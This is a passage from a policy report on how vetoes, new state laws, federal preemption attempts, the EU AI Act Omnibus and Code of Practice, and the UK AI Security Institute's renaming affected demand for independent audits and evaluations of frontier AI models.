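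Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against unauthorized access, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have had to describe how the developer would test for critical harms and when it would order a shutdown, precisely enough for an outsider to check whether staff had followed it. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm. It would also have had to keep test records that let third parties repeat the tests, but not to publish them. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not have released the model.

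Starting on January 1, 2026, the developer would have had to hire an independent auditor each year and give it unredacted documents. The auditor would have reported on the developer's compliance and internal controls, and the developer would have had to publish a redacted copy of the report. Because the audit covered all of the developer's safety duties, the auditor would have had to judge whether the developer had taken reasonable care in its testing. The bill did not require the auditor to test the model, and a developer could have done all of its testing in-house.

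Under SB 1047, a nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's regulations, including binding audit rules due by January 1, 2027. The board would have had seats for experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, as well as for industry and the open-source community. The audit rules had to be consistent with guidance from the US AI Safety Institute and NIST, so California's auditors would have depended partly on the institute, which Howard Lutnick redirected in June 2025.

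The state attorney general could have sued for a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model with $100 million in training compute, the maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million. But these penalties would have applied only to violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that created an imminent threat to public safety. A developer whose only violation was skipping its audit would more likely have faced a court order to hire an auditor.

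### How much work the audits would have brought

A reasonable estimate is that SB 1047 would have covered between four and fifteen developers in 2026. The minimum is based on a House draft of June 2026 that would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The maximum is the top of the Commerce Department's estimate for the federal reporting duty. The number was probably closer to four, because Commerce also counted owners of large computing clusters and did not apply a cost condition.

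The bill required one audit per developer each year, whatever the number of its models:

- minimum: 4 developers × 1 audit = 4 audits a year;
- maximum: 15 developers × 1 audit = 15 audits a year.

The amount of work depends on how long an audit takes, which is a guess because no law had yet required this kind of audit. If each audit took ten specialists three months, four audits would occupy 10 people for a year (4 × 10 × 0.25) and fifteen would occupy about 38, somewhat more than the US institute's staff. The market would have been small, but Convergence Analysis had found arguably only one reputable outside auditor of frontier models in 2024, so even four paid audits a year could have supported a second or third organization.

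The bill would also have created work inside the companies by requiring them to have tests that outsiders could repeat and to send the attorney general a yearly statement of compliance. Large developers already evaluated their models, so much of this testing would have happened anyway, and the bill would mainly have changed who checked the results.

### Newsom's reasons and the replies

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so imposed strict standards on even the basic functions of a large system. The first objection implies that the bill covered too little, and the second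 that it covered too much.

His other main reason was a lack of evidence. He agreed with the bill's sponsor that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and he accepted that the state might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. But he wanted rules based on empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, and he pointed to the US AI Safety Institute's work as an example.

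The bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, called the veto a setback for public oversight of powerful companies and argued that nobody could enforce the developers' voluntary commitments. Newsom had pointed out that 32 of the 50 leading AI companies are in California to show how much the state had at stake. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), Wiener's allies at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action used the same figure to argue that the veto set back responsible AI development around the world.

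Newsom was right that the bill had a gap: it had no counterpart to the lower threshold for biological models in Biden's order. The yearly updates would not have closed the gap, because the $100 million condition would still have excluded a cheap, specialized model. That is a reason to cover more models, but it does not explain why the largest developers should go without an audit. Operations and cost also have a practical advantage over a direct measure of risk, because a developer can estimate them before training starts, when the bill's first duties would have applied.

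Newsom's argument about evidence is harder to settle. The bill would have produced some of the evidence he wanted, in test records and published audit reports. But Convergence Analysis had warned that no reliable safety tests existed for a law to require, and auditors would have worked through 2026 without binding state rules. Whether the bill was premature depends on whether auditors learn their methods by doing audits or need them first.

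Later laws suggest that SB 1047's measure of size was not the real obstacle. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, uses the same 10^26 threshold and places its heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million, which is an even poorer indicator of a particular model's risk. SB 53 left out SB 1047's yearly audit and its ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

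### Disclosure in California and New York

The expert panel Newsom convened reported in June 2025. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, describes independent evaluation as one of the panel's primary recommendations. SB 53 does not require it. Nolan (2025), in *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*, reported that the law requires major AI companies to disclose their safety protocols and protects whistleblowers. A developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new model, a report that includes the extent to which third-party evaluators took part in its risk assessments. A company that used no third-party evaluators can comply by saying so. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, the day SB 1047's audits would have begun.

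New York came closer to requiring audits. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act at first contained an audit requirement similar to Illinois's, but that it disappeared during months of negotiations in which industry had a strong influence. The final act resembles California's but differs in some details, such as requiring developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, where California allows 15 days. Neither state requires developers to undergo independent audits, according to the law firm Cooley (2026).

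These laws still help evaluators a little. Outsiders can compare a developer's conduct with its published framework, and a company may find it awkward to report that no independent evaluator examined its model. Neither effect guarantees evaluators a contract, access to a model or a budget.

### Illinois and the first audit duty

On July 6, 2026, about 21 months after Newsom's veto, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It restored the audit requirement that the veto had taken away, this time in Illinois. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes its terms. The act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its audit requirement applies to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must hire an independent auditor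 every year from January 1, 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act and explains any deviation. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

Under the version of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor must see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act, though the developer may forbid copying or require the auditor to read documents on its premises. The auditor also needs experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. A large accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring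 specialists from an evaluation group, and much of the work may reach such groups this way.

The Illinois act requires a narrower audit than SB 1047 would have. Under SB 1047, an auditor would have examined whether a developer took reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. In Illinois, the auditor checks whether the developer has published the required documents and follows its own framework. The NYU Stern Center calls this relatively modest because the audit doesn't assess a model's capabilities or whether its safeguards are adequate. It adds that some existing frameworks are too vague to audit, such as when a company says it "may also solicit external expert input".

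But the same design could produce demand for evaluation itself. The framework must describe the developer's approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. If a developer commits to outside tests before each release, it has to carry them out, and the auditor can report a failure to do so. The act does not set a minimum, so developers will largely decide how much outside evaluation they owe, and they have a legal reason to promise little.

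Skipping the audit is also riskier in Illinois than it would have been under SB 1047. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A missing audit counts as a violation, and the attorney general doesn't have to show that it harmed anyone. For a company that barely reaches the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. That is a small penalty, and a large developer may care more about publicity.

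OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill, but three trade groups, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the audit requirement as premature, arguing that there were no certified auditors, established methods or accepted safety standards. The NYU Stern Center replied that the delay until 2028 leaves time to prepare and that the requirement itself will encourage people to develop the expertise. This is plausible, though eighteen months is not long for a new profession to agree on what counts as good work.

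SB 1047 would have required audits from January 1, 2026, and Illinois will require them from January 1, 2028, so the veto delayed the first audit duty in a US state by two years. Developers would have gone through two yearly rounds of audits in that time, or between 8 (2 × 4) and 30 (2 × 15) audits using the earlier estimates. This assumes that no court would have blocked SB 1047 and that nothing will stop the Illinois duty before 2028. The delay continues in California, where most of the leading developers are based, because the state still does not require audits.

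### California's rules for auditors

California's most recent laws deal with auditors. On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed McNerney's SB 813 and a companion bill, AB 1405. SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency must consider their technical staff, handling of conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. These organizations may charge the companies market rates, but their fees may not depend on the result.

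Under the law, no developer has to engage such an organization or undergo an audit to operate in California. The main incentive is that if someone sues a developer for harm that an AI system caused, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. A developer that expects lawsuits might pay for an audit for that reason alone.

An earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to write minimum compliance standards and more demanding safety standards, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Legislators removed the commission on August 24, about two weeks before Newsom signed the bill. BSA, a software industry association, welcomed the change and the explicit statement that audits were optional, but still considered a separate California scheme premature.

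AB 1405 regulates the auditors more strictly. According to CalMatters, it requires the state to open a registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029 and to let people report misconduct by those who register. From that date, unregistered auditors may not offer, sell or conduct audits that assess compliance with state law. Registration could protect customers from unqualified firms, but it also means fees and paperwork for small research groups, and the laws do not guarantee them any clients.

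Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that she saw the two laws as a first step toward a system where more audits are required or expected. OpenAI said it would prefer a federal requirement but called California's laws a step in the right direction. McNerney's office presented SB 813 as the first law of its kind in the country, but Virginia had approved a framework for independent verification organizations five months earlier, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026).

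| Law | Status | Outside audit or evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Would have required yearly audits from 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | Optional; developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| New York, RAISE Act | Enacted without its audit clause | Optional; developers must disclose their risk assessments |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Requires yearly audits from 2028; outside evaluation depends on the developer's framework |
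| California, SB 813 | Signed September 2026 | Optional; the state will designate qualified organizations |
| California, AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | Optional for developers; auditors must register from 2029 |

### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress could override all of these laws through preemption, the doctrine that a valid federal law displaces state law that conflicts with it. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

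Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge those laws. The order also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement that federal regulation already displaces some state AI laws. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel a state law.

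Pressure from Washington may have worked even without that power. Utah Republican representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. A House committee approved it without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable, and the bill then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it and before any court had ruled. EPIC said the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements. Other opponents had also wanted changes, so the lawsuits may explain only part of the retreat. Illinois and California still passed their laws under the same pressure.

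Industry's case for a single federal standard rests mainly on cost. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and estimated, using its own assumptions, that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The complaint about conflicting laws also applies less to frontier developers than to other companies, because California, New York and Illinois use the same thresholds for computing operations and revenue. A developer that complies with the Illinois act has already done much of what the other two states require.

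Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill that two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released in June 2026. The draft paired federal audits with a three-year override of state laws, and more than 200 state lawmakers signed a letter against the override. Had Congress enacted it at the end of 2026, the override would have lasted until the end of 2029, and if it had covered the Illinois act, it would have removed the first two yearly audits. In July the same two members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. The word "new" leaves room for dispute over whether the bar would apply to state duties that are already law but have not yet begun.

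On November 19 Trahan proposed turning this clause into a federal minimum. States could then keep laws that protect the public more than the federal law does. The Illinois audit would probably survive unless Congress adopted a stricter audit of its own. Trahan has not yet released the full text, so it is unclear who would decide which law is more protective. At a Washington panel on December 1, Butler argued that Congress should match the strongest state protections. Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, wanted one standard for all 50 states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

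By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI rules. A federal law that weakens those rules became less likely after the November elections, because Democrats won majorities in both houses and will hold 30 governorships. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expect that states may move faster than Congress. Fiefia, who won a seat in the Utah Senate, plans to reintroduce his bill in the coming session.

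## What did the change of priorities in the EU and the UK do to demand for evaluation?

The European Union passed its AI Act before the American reversals began. Trump ended Biden's order with a signature, but changing the Act's duties required an amendment. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, had to propose it, and the European Parliament and the member states' ministers had to approve it. The amendment they agreed to in 2026 postponed some of the Act's demand for evaluation and left the rest in place. The United Kingdom had no such statute, so a minister could redirect its testing institute with an announcement.

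### Products and models under the AI Act

The AI Act requires evaluation of finished AI systems with high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants or helping a medical device reach a diagnosis. Before selling such a system, the developer must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks its data, documentation, accuracy, security and human oversight against the Act's requirements.

Article 55 of the Act separately covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, the EU's legal category for frontier models. Developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. They must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models.

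Conformity assessment and frontier evaluation call for different people. A conformity assessor checks a product against a list of requirements, as an inspector does with a lift or a pacemaker, while a group like METR tries to find out what a new model can do, often without an agreed method. A delay to conformity assessment therefore has little effect on frontier evaluators, although it matters a great deal to the certification industry.

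Conformity assessment also creates less work for outside evaluators than its name suggests. Developers assess most stand-alone high-risk systems themselves, including those used in hiring, education and credit. Only a few cases require a notified body, an independent organization that a member state has authorized to assess products. These are mainly products that already need outside inspection under EU safety law, such as many medical devices. Biometric systems also require one if the developer has not fully applied the EU's official technical standards or if no such standards exist.

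### Sixteen months for systems, twelve for products

The amendment is Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, it took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the high-risk duties were due to start. Those duties now apply to stand-alone systems from December 2, 2027. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the uses affected.

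The Omnibus moved the deadline for AI embedded in products already covered by EU safety law from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028, a delay of 12 months. It delayed stand-alone systems by 16 months. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation, counts both delays from August 2026, but that was the original deadline only for stand-alone systems.

The National Law Review warned companies against treating the Omnibus as a broad pause, and much of the Act did go ahead. The *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, shows that the Act's general application date did not move. It also shows that member states have until August 2, 2027 to open a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out AI systems under an authority's supervision.

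The Omnibus removed some demand altogether. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reports that, after lobbying by the German chancellor, negotiators agreed in May 2026 that AI in machinery would not have to satisfy both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. A manufacturer of industrial robots will still need to show that its robots are safe, but an assessor who had prepared to test them against the AI Act has lost that work. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the Omnibus's official title, which confirms that it also amends the Machinery Regulation.

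Other changes may help evaluators. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. Testing whether hiring software treats ethnic groups differently requires data on ethnicity, and EU privacy law restricts the use of such data. The Omnibus therefore made one of the tests needed to assess hiring software easier to run, although it postponed the duty to do the assessment.

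### Late standards and waiting assessors

The delay has a practical justification. The Act sets broad requirements, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and relies on technical standards to turn them into something an assessor can check. A company that follows a harmonized standard, meaning one that the EU has officially recognized, is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards by April 2025, but the core ones were still unfinished when it proposed the Omnibus in November 2025.

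The Commission also missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. The law firm Paul, Weiss reported in July that the guidelines were still drafts. A developer that does not know whether the duties cover its system is unlikely to pay for an assessment.

Without the Omnibus, assessors would have started work with no agreed standards, and two of them might have reached opposite conclusions about the same product. The three trade groups that opposed the Illinois audit requirement warned of the same problem there. For companies, waiting is cheaper than passing one assessment in 2026 and another once the standards are ready.

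The delay is expensive, however, for notified bodies that prepared early. If one hired five specialists at €100,000 a year each to assess products from August 2027, it now has to pay them €500,000 for another year in which no customers are legally required to use its services. A large certification company can probably move them to other work, but a small firm that specialized in AI may go out of business.

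Waiting for standards may also permanently shrink the market for outside assessment. The developer of a biometric system must use a notified body if no harmonized standard exists, but may assess itself once there is a standard and it has followed that standard in full. If CEN and CENELEC finish the standards before December 2027, some developers who would have needed an outside assessor in 2026 will no longer need one.

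### The withdrawn liability directive

The Commission had proposed another source of demand, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would have helped people who sued over harm from AI but could not see inside the system. A court could have ordered the developer of a high-risk system to hand over evidence. If the claimant showed that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, the court could, under some conditions, have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output or failure.

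Under such rules, a developer with good test records can more easily show that it met its duties or offer another explanation of what happened. Insurers would have had a reason to ask for the same records before selling cover. California's SB 813 now uses a weaker version of this incentive by making certain audits relevant evidence in court. The directive would have made testing worth paying for even where no authority checked, though it did not require any company to hire an evaluator.

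In February 2025 the Commission listed its proposed AI Liability Directive for withdrawal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The effect on demand for evaluation is hard to estimate, since the directive was never law and the Parliament and member states might have weakened it. The EU also kept part of the incentive to evaluate. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It covers death, injury, property damage and loss of data, but not a job offer lost because of a biased system, so the withdrawal mainly reduced the legal pressure to test for discrimination.

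### When the Code of Practice requires an outside evaluator

The duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk began on August 2, 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them. Article 55 requires evaluation but lets developers do it in-house. The demand for outside evaluators comes from the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. The Code is voluntary, and developers may show compliance with the Act in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Code in 2025, xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

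Signatories must analyze at least four risks for each model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A signatory's own staff must test the model for each risk, and qualified independent evaluators must also test it unless one of two exceptions applies.

One exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to that risk. The signatory must show all of the following:

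- it does not foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause the harm;
- the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error and minor gains that do not materially increase the risk;
- it knows of no difference in design, abilities or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains three sister models and releases them together. If the developer demonstrates that the strongest model is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has little left to do for them. This is sensible, because three full rounds of testing would teach evaluators little more than one round would.

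The choice of reference model is a weaker point. A reference model must normally have gone through the full risk assessment, but the Code also accepts one that was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, if the signatory knows it well and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. A developer could therefore use a model that no outside evaluator has tested to exempt a new one from external evaluation. The benchmark condition limits this, because a new model that clearly outperforms those of mid-2025 does not qualify, and any new flagship should clearly outperform them.

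The other exception applies when a signatory cannot find qualified evaluators. It must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified any evaluators it identified. It may then proceed without them, but must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. How often developers can use this exception depends on the supply of evaluators, which Convergence Analysis found to be tiny in 2024. The Code also sets a demanding standard for evaluators, who need expertise in the particular risk, experience of testing models and proper information security.

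The terms for evaluators who qualify are good on paper. They must receive enough access, information, computing power and time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. Where appropriate, access includes a version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

A rough calculation shows how much work this could bring. Suppose five developers each release two models a year that need full testing:

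- 5 developers × 2 models × 4 risks = 40 external evaluations a year;
- 40 evaluations × 4 weeks = 160 team-weeks, or about three and a half teams working all year.

With four people in each team, that is about 14 full-time jobs. The figure would rise if evaluators needed longer than the minimum and fall if one team could test for several risks at once. This market is small, but it is comparable to the 10 to 38 people that SB 1047's audits might have employed, and the work consists of actual tests of models.

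After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, and they normally cannot delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days. These terms suit university groups and nonprofits, which have often had to work with whatever access a developer chose to give them. The terms don't include payment, so these groups still need their own funding.

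### The Commission as enforcer and customer

For the first year, companies had legal duties that nobody could enforce. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, require access to a model and order its recall. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with €10 billion in revenue, the maximum is €300 million, while Illinois can seek $1 million for a first violation. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

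Before the enforcement date, European officials depended on developers to cooperate voluntarily, as the American center still does. Pisonero Hernández reported in Agence Europe that Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that complying with requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory in August. Developers now have to cooperate whether or not they signed the Code.

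The Commission needs people who can use these powers. About 40 of the 140 staff in its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, work on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises the office on evaluation methods and on which models pose systemic risk (CAIS's *Research Scientist Mantas Mazeika Appointed to the EU AI Act Scientific Panel* (2026) describes its role). The panel can also alert the office to a dangerous model, which gives the Commission grounds to evaluate it.

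The office also buys evaluation from outside contractors. In 2025 it issued a tender worth €9,080,000, which Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes as support for monitoring compliance. Under the terms in the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, contractors run workshops on how harms might occur, set thresholds, adapt existing public tests, and build new ones that stay private to the Commission. They also carry out red-teaming and uplift studies on request. An uplift study measures how much better people perform a dangerous task with a model's help than without it.

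The tender had six parts, five for specific risks and one for software to test AI agents. The known contractors include several of the specialist groups that built their programs in expectation of regulation:

| Risk | Known contractors |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | FAR.AI (leader), SecureBio and SaferAI; GovAI, Nemesys Insights and EquiStamp as subcontractors |
| Loss of control | METR, EquiStamp and Epoch AI |
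| Harmful manipulation | FAR.AI, as a subcontractor for red-teaming |
| Sociotechnical risks | Technopolis Group, with TNO, Algorithm Audit, WIK-Consult, Spark and academics from Leiden and Oxford |

The weapons contract runs for three years, according to FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). Technopolis Group, a research consultancy, expects its project to last until the end of 2028. EU procurement records show the awards for work on loss of control, according to The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026).

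The tender is modest, at about €3 million a year for three years. If its six parts were equal, each would be worth about €500,000 a year. The weapons consortium has six members, so an equal split would leave each with roughly €84,000 a year, less than the cost of one experienced engineer. These groups benefit more from the connection to a regulator and a steady three-year project than from the income.

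They also show that an evaluator need not depend on a single government. SecureBio (2026), a nonprofit that studies biological threats, described its share as its second major government contract for such evaluations, after one from the American center. It will add an existing test of virology skills to the Commission's framework. Work for one government can therefore help a group win a contract from another, at least on subjects that both still care about.

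The Code tells developers to hire qualified independent evaluators, but the pool of specialists is small, and the Commission has hired several of the obvious candidates to help it check those developers. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, according to The Irish Times. A group that builds the regulator's private tests would have a conflict of interest if a developer paid it to prepare for those tests. If such groups turn developers down, developers will find it easier to claim that no qualified evaluator was available.

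Outside researchers will not be able to repeat the Commission's private tests, just as they cannot repeat some of CAISI's, so the Commission will need to publish enough about its methods for others to trust the results.

### The United Kingdom's change of name

Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

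The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle left those subjects to other programs in his department, including one that funds technical remedies for discrimination. He also created a criminal misuse team that works with the interior ministry, and told the institute to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed".

eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* treats this as a significant departure from the mission of 2023, which had included social harms such as bias and misinformation. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, insisted that its focus had been on security from the start, as Fortune (2025) reported. The two accounts are compatible. The institute's official mission had been broad, but its best-known tests, including those of o1, concerned cyber and biological risks.

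Critics worried about the subjects that Kyle had removed from the AI Security Institute's remit. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected to the decision, although Kyle had said that the AI Security Institute's work "won't change". Researchers who test models for discrimination could no longer partner with the AI Security Institute, and the programs Kyle named as substitutes do not offer the same access to unreleased models.

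AI safety researchers lost much less. Kyle's letter ends by saying that danger might come from AI models themselves, not only from people who misuse them, and he wrote that the government must not ignore this possibility. The institute's purchases fit that statement. Before the renaming, it had a £2.3 million contract to administer a fund for outside evaluations, according to Contracts Finder (2025), the government's procurement site. On July 1, 2025, nearly five months after the renaming, it signed another contract, listed on Find Tender as *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*. Lutnick had left autonomy off the American center's list a month earlier.

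The institute also kept its role in international science. DSIT's notice *International Resource* (2025) shows that it was still hosting the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report. The report kept "safety" in its title, but the international network of testing bodies dropped the word. Ten governments, including the EU, had launched the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and in December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American and British members had both already given up the word "safety", and the new name describes the network's testing work more exactly. The Code of Practice, published five months before the change, uses the old name.

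### The missing British law and the size of the institute

The governing Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In November 2024 Kyle said that a bill would turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and make the institute independent of ministers. The government has not introduced the bill. British press reports in early 2025 attributed the delay partly to the government's wish to stay close to the Trump administration.

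The institute therefore has no basis in statute, and a developer may legally refuse to give it a model. Evaluators lost no existing work because of the missing bill, but those who had expected compulsory tests for British developers and their foreign competitors are still waiting for that market.

Money has protected the institute better than law. It has put its budget at about £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100, compared with about 30 people at the American institute in early 2025. Published comparisons make the British body either almost six times or about eight times as large as the American one. The difference comes mostly from what counts as the American budget. At an exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound, £66 million is about $88 million:

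- $88 million ÷ $15 million, Transformer's estimate of the American center's total funding in 2026, including its loan = 5.9;
- $88 million ÷ $10 million, its yearly appropriation alone = 8.8.

At $1.25 to the pound, the second figure falls to about 8.3, so "about eight" probably combines the appropriation with a weaker pound or a slightly lower British budget. The ratio of almost six is better for comparing what the two bodies could spend in 2026, and the higher ratio is better for comparing what they can rely on once the loan ends. Neither ratio measures testing capacity, because the British budget also funds grants to outside researchers.

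### Cut, delayed and grown

Most of the European demand that disappeared would have come from proposals that never became law. The Commission withdrew a directive that the Parliament and member states had not passed, and British ministers never introduced their frontier AI bill. The exceptions are AI Act assessments of machinery and the British institute's work on bias, which are losses for the people who do that work. Conformity assessment of other high-risk systems has only been postponed, but a second postponement would make it hard for notified bodies to justify keeping specialists.

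Demand for tests of frontier models grew in both the EU and the UK. The EU backed this testing with legal duties, an enforcer that can impose large fines, and paid contracts, and the UK kept a large budget for it. Evaluators of weapons, cyber and loss-of-control risks therefore had more European customers in 2026 than in 2024, but researchers on discrimination had less reason to expect customers.

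That growth is not permanent either. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025) reports that the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund that ends in 2027, pays for the contracts. They run for about a year beyond that, and any successors will depend on the EU's next long-term budget.

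## Did money and work for evaluators fall?

Governments pay for only part of the research on testing AI models. Foundations, private investors and developers also fund it, and they do not need a law to do so. If the reversals had ended demand for evaluators' work, these funders should have cut their spending, or at least stopped increasing it, after the California veto, the revocation of Biden's order or the renaming of the two institutes. Published figures show that funding fell sharply in one area, American university research on subjects such as misinformation and diversity. But they also show that one grantmaker, which supplies much of the philanthropic money for AI safety, doubled its spending in 2025 and expected almost to triple it in 2026.

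### A federal safety program that lapsed early

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the basic research at American universities, supported AI safety before Biden signed his order. Its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) invited proposals from February of that year. NSF's partners were Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization that contributed $5 million, and Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money.

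NSF later announced $10.9 million for eleven projects, or about $1 million each. Most teams were designing safer learning algorithms for robots, cars or power systems. At least two teams worked mainly on testing. Researchers at the University of Virginia planned to generate rare but realistic traffic scenarios that make self-driving software fail, and a team from the University of Nebraska and Augusta University worked on general methods for assessing the safety of systems that learn.

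NSF has since archived the program. Its last deadline for proposals was January 16, 2024, a year before Trump revoked Biden's order, so the dates give no reason to blame the revocation. NSF might still have held another round under a different president.

### The grants that NSF canceled

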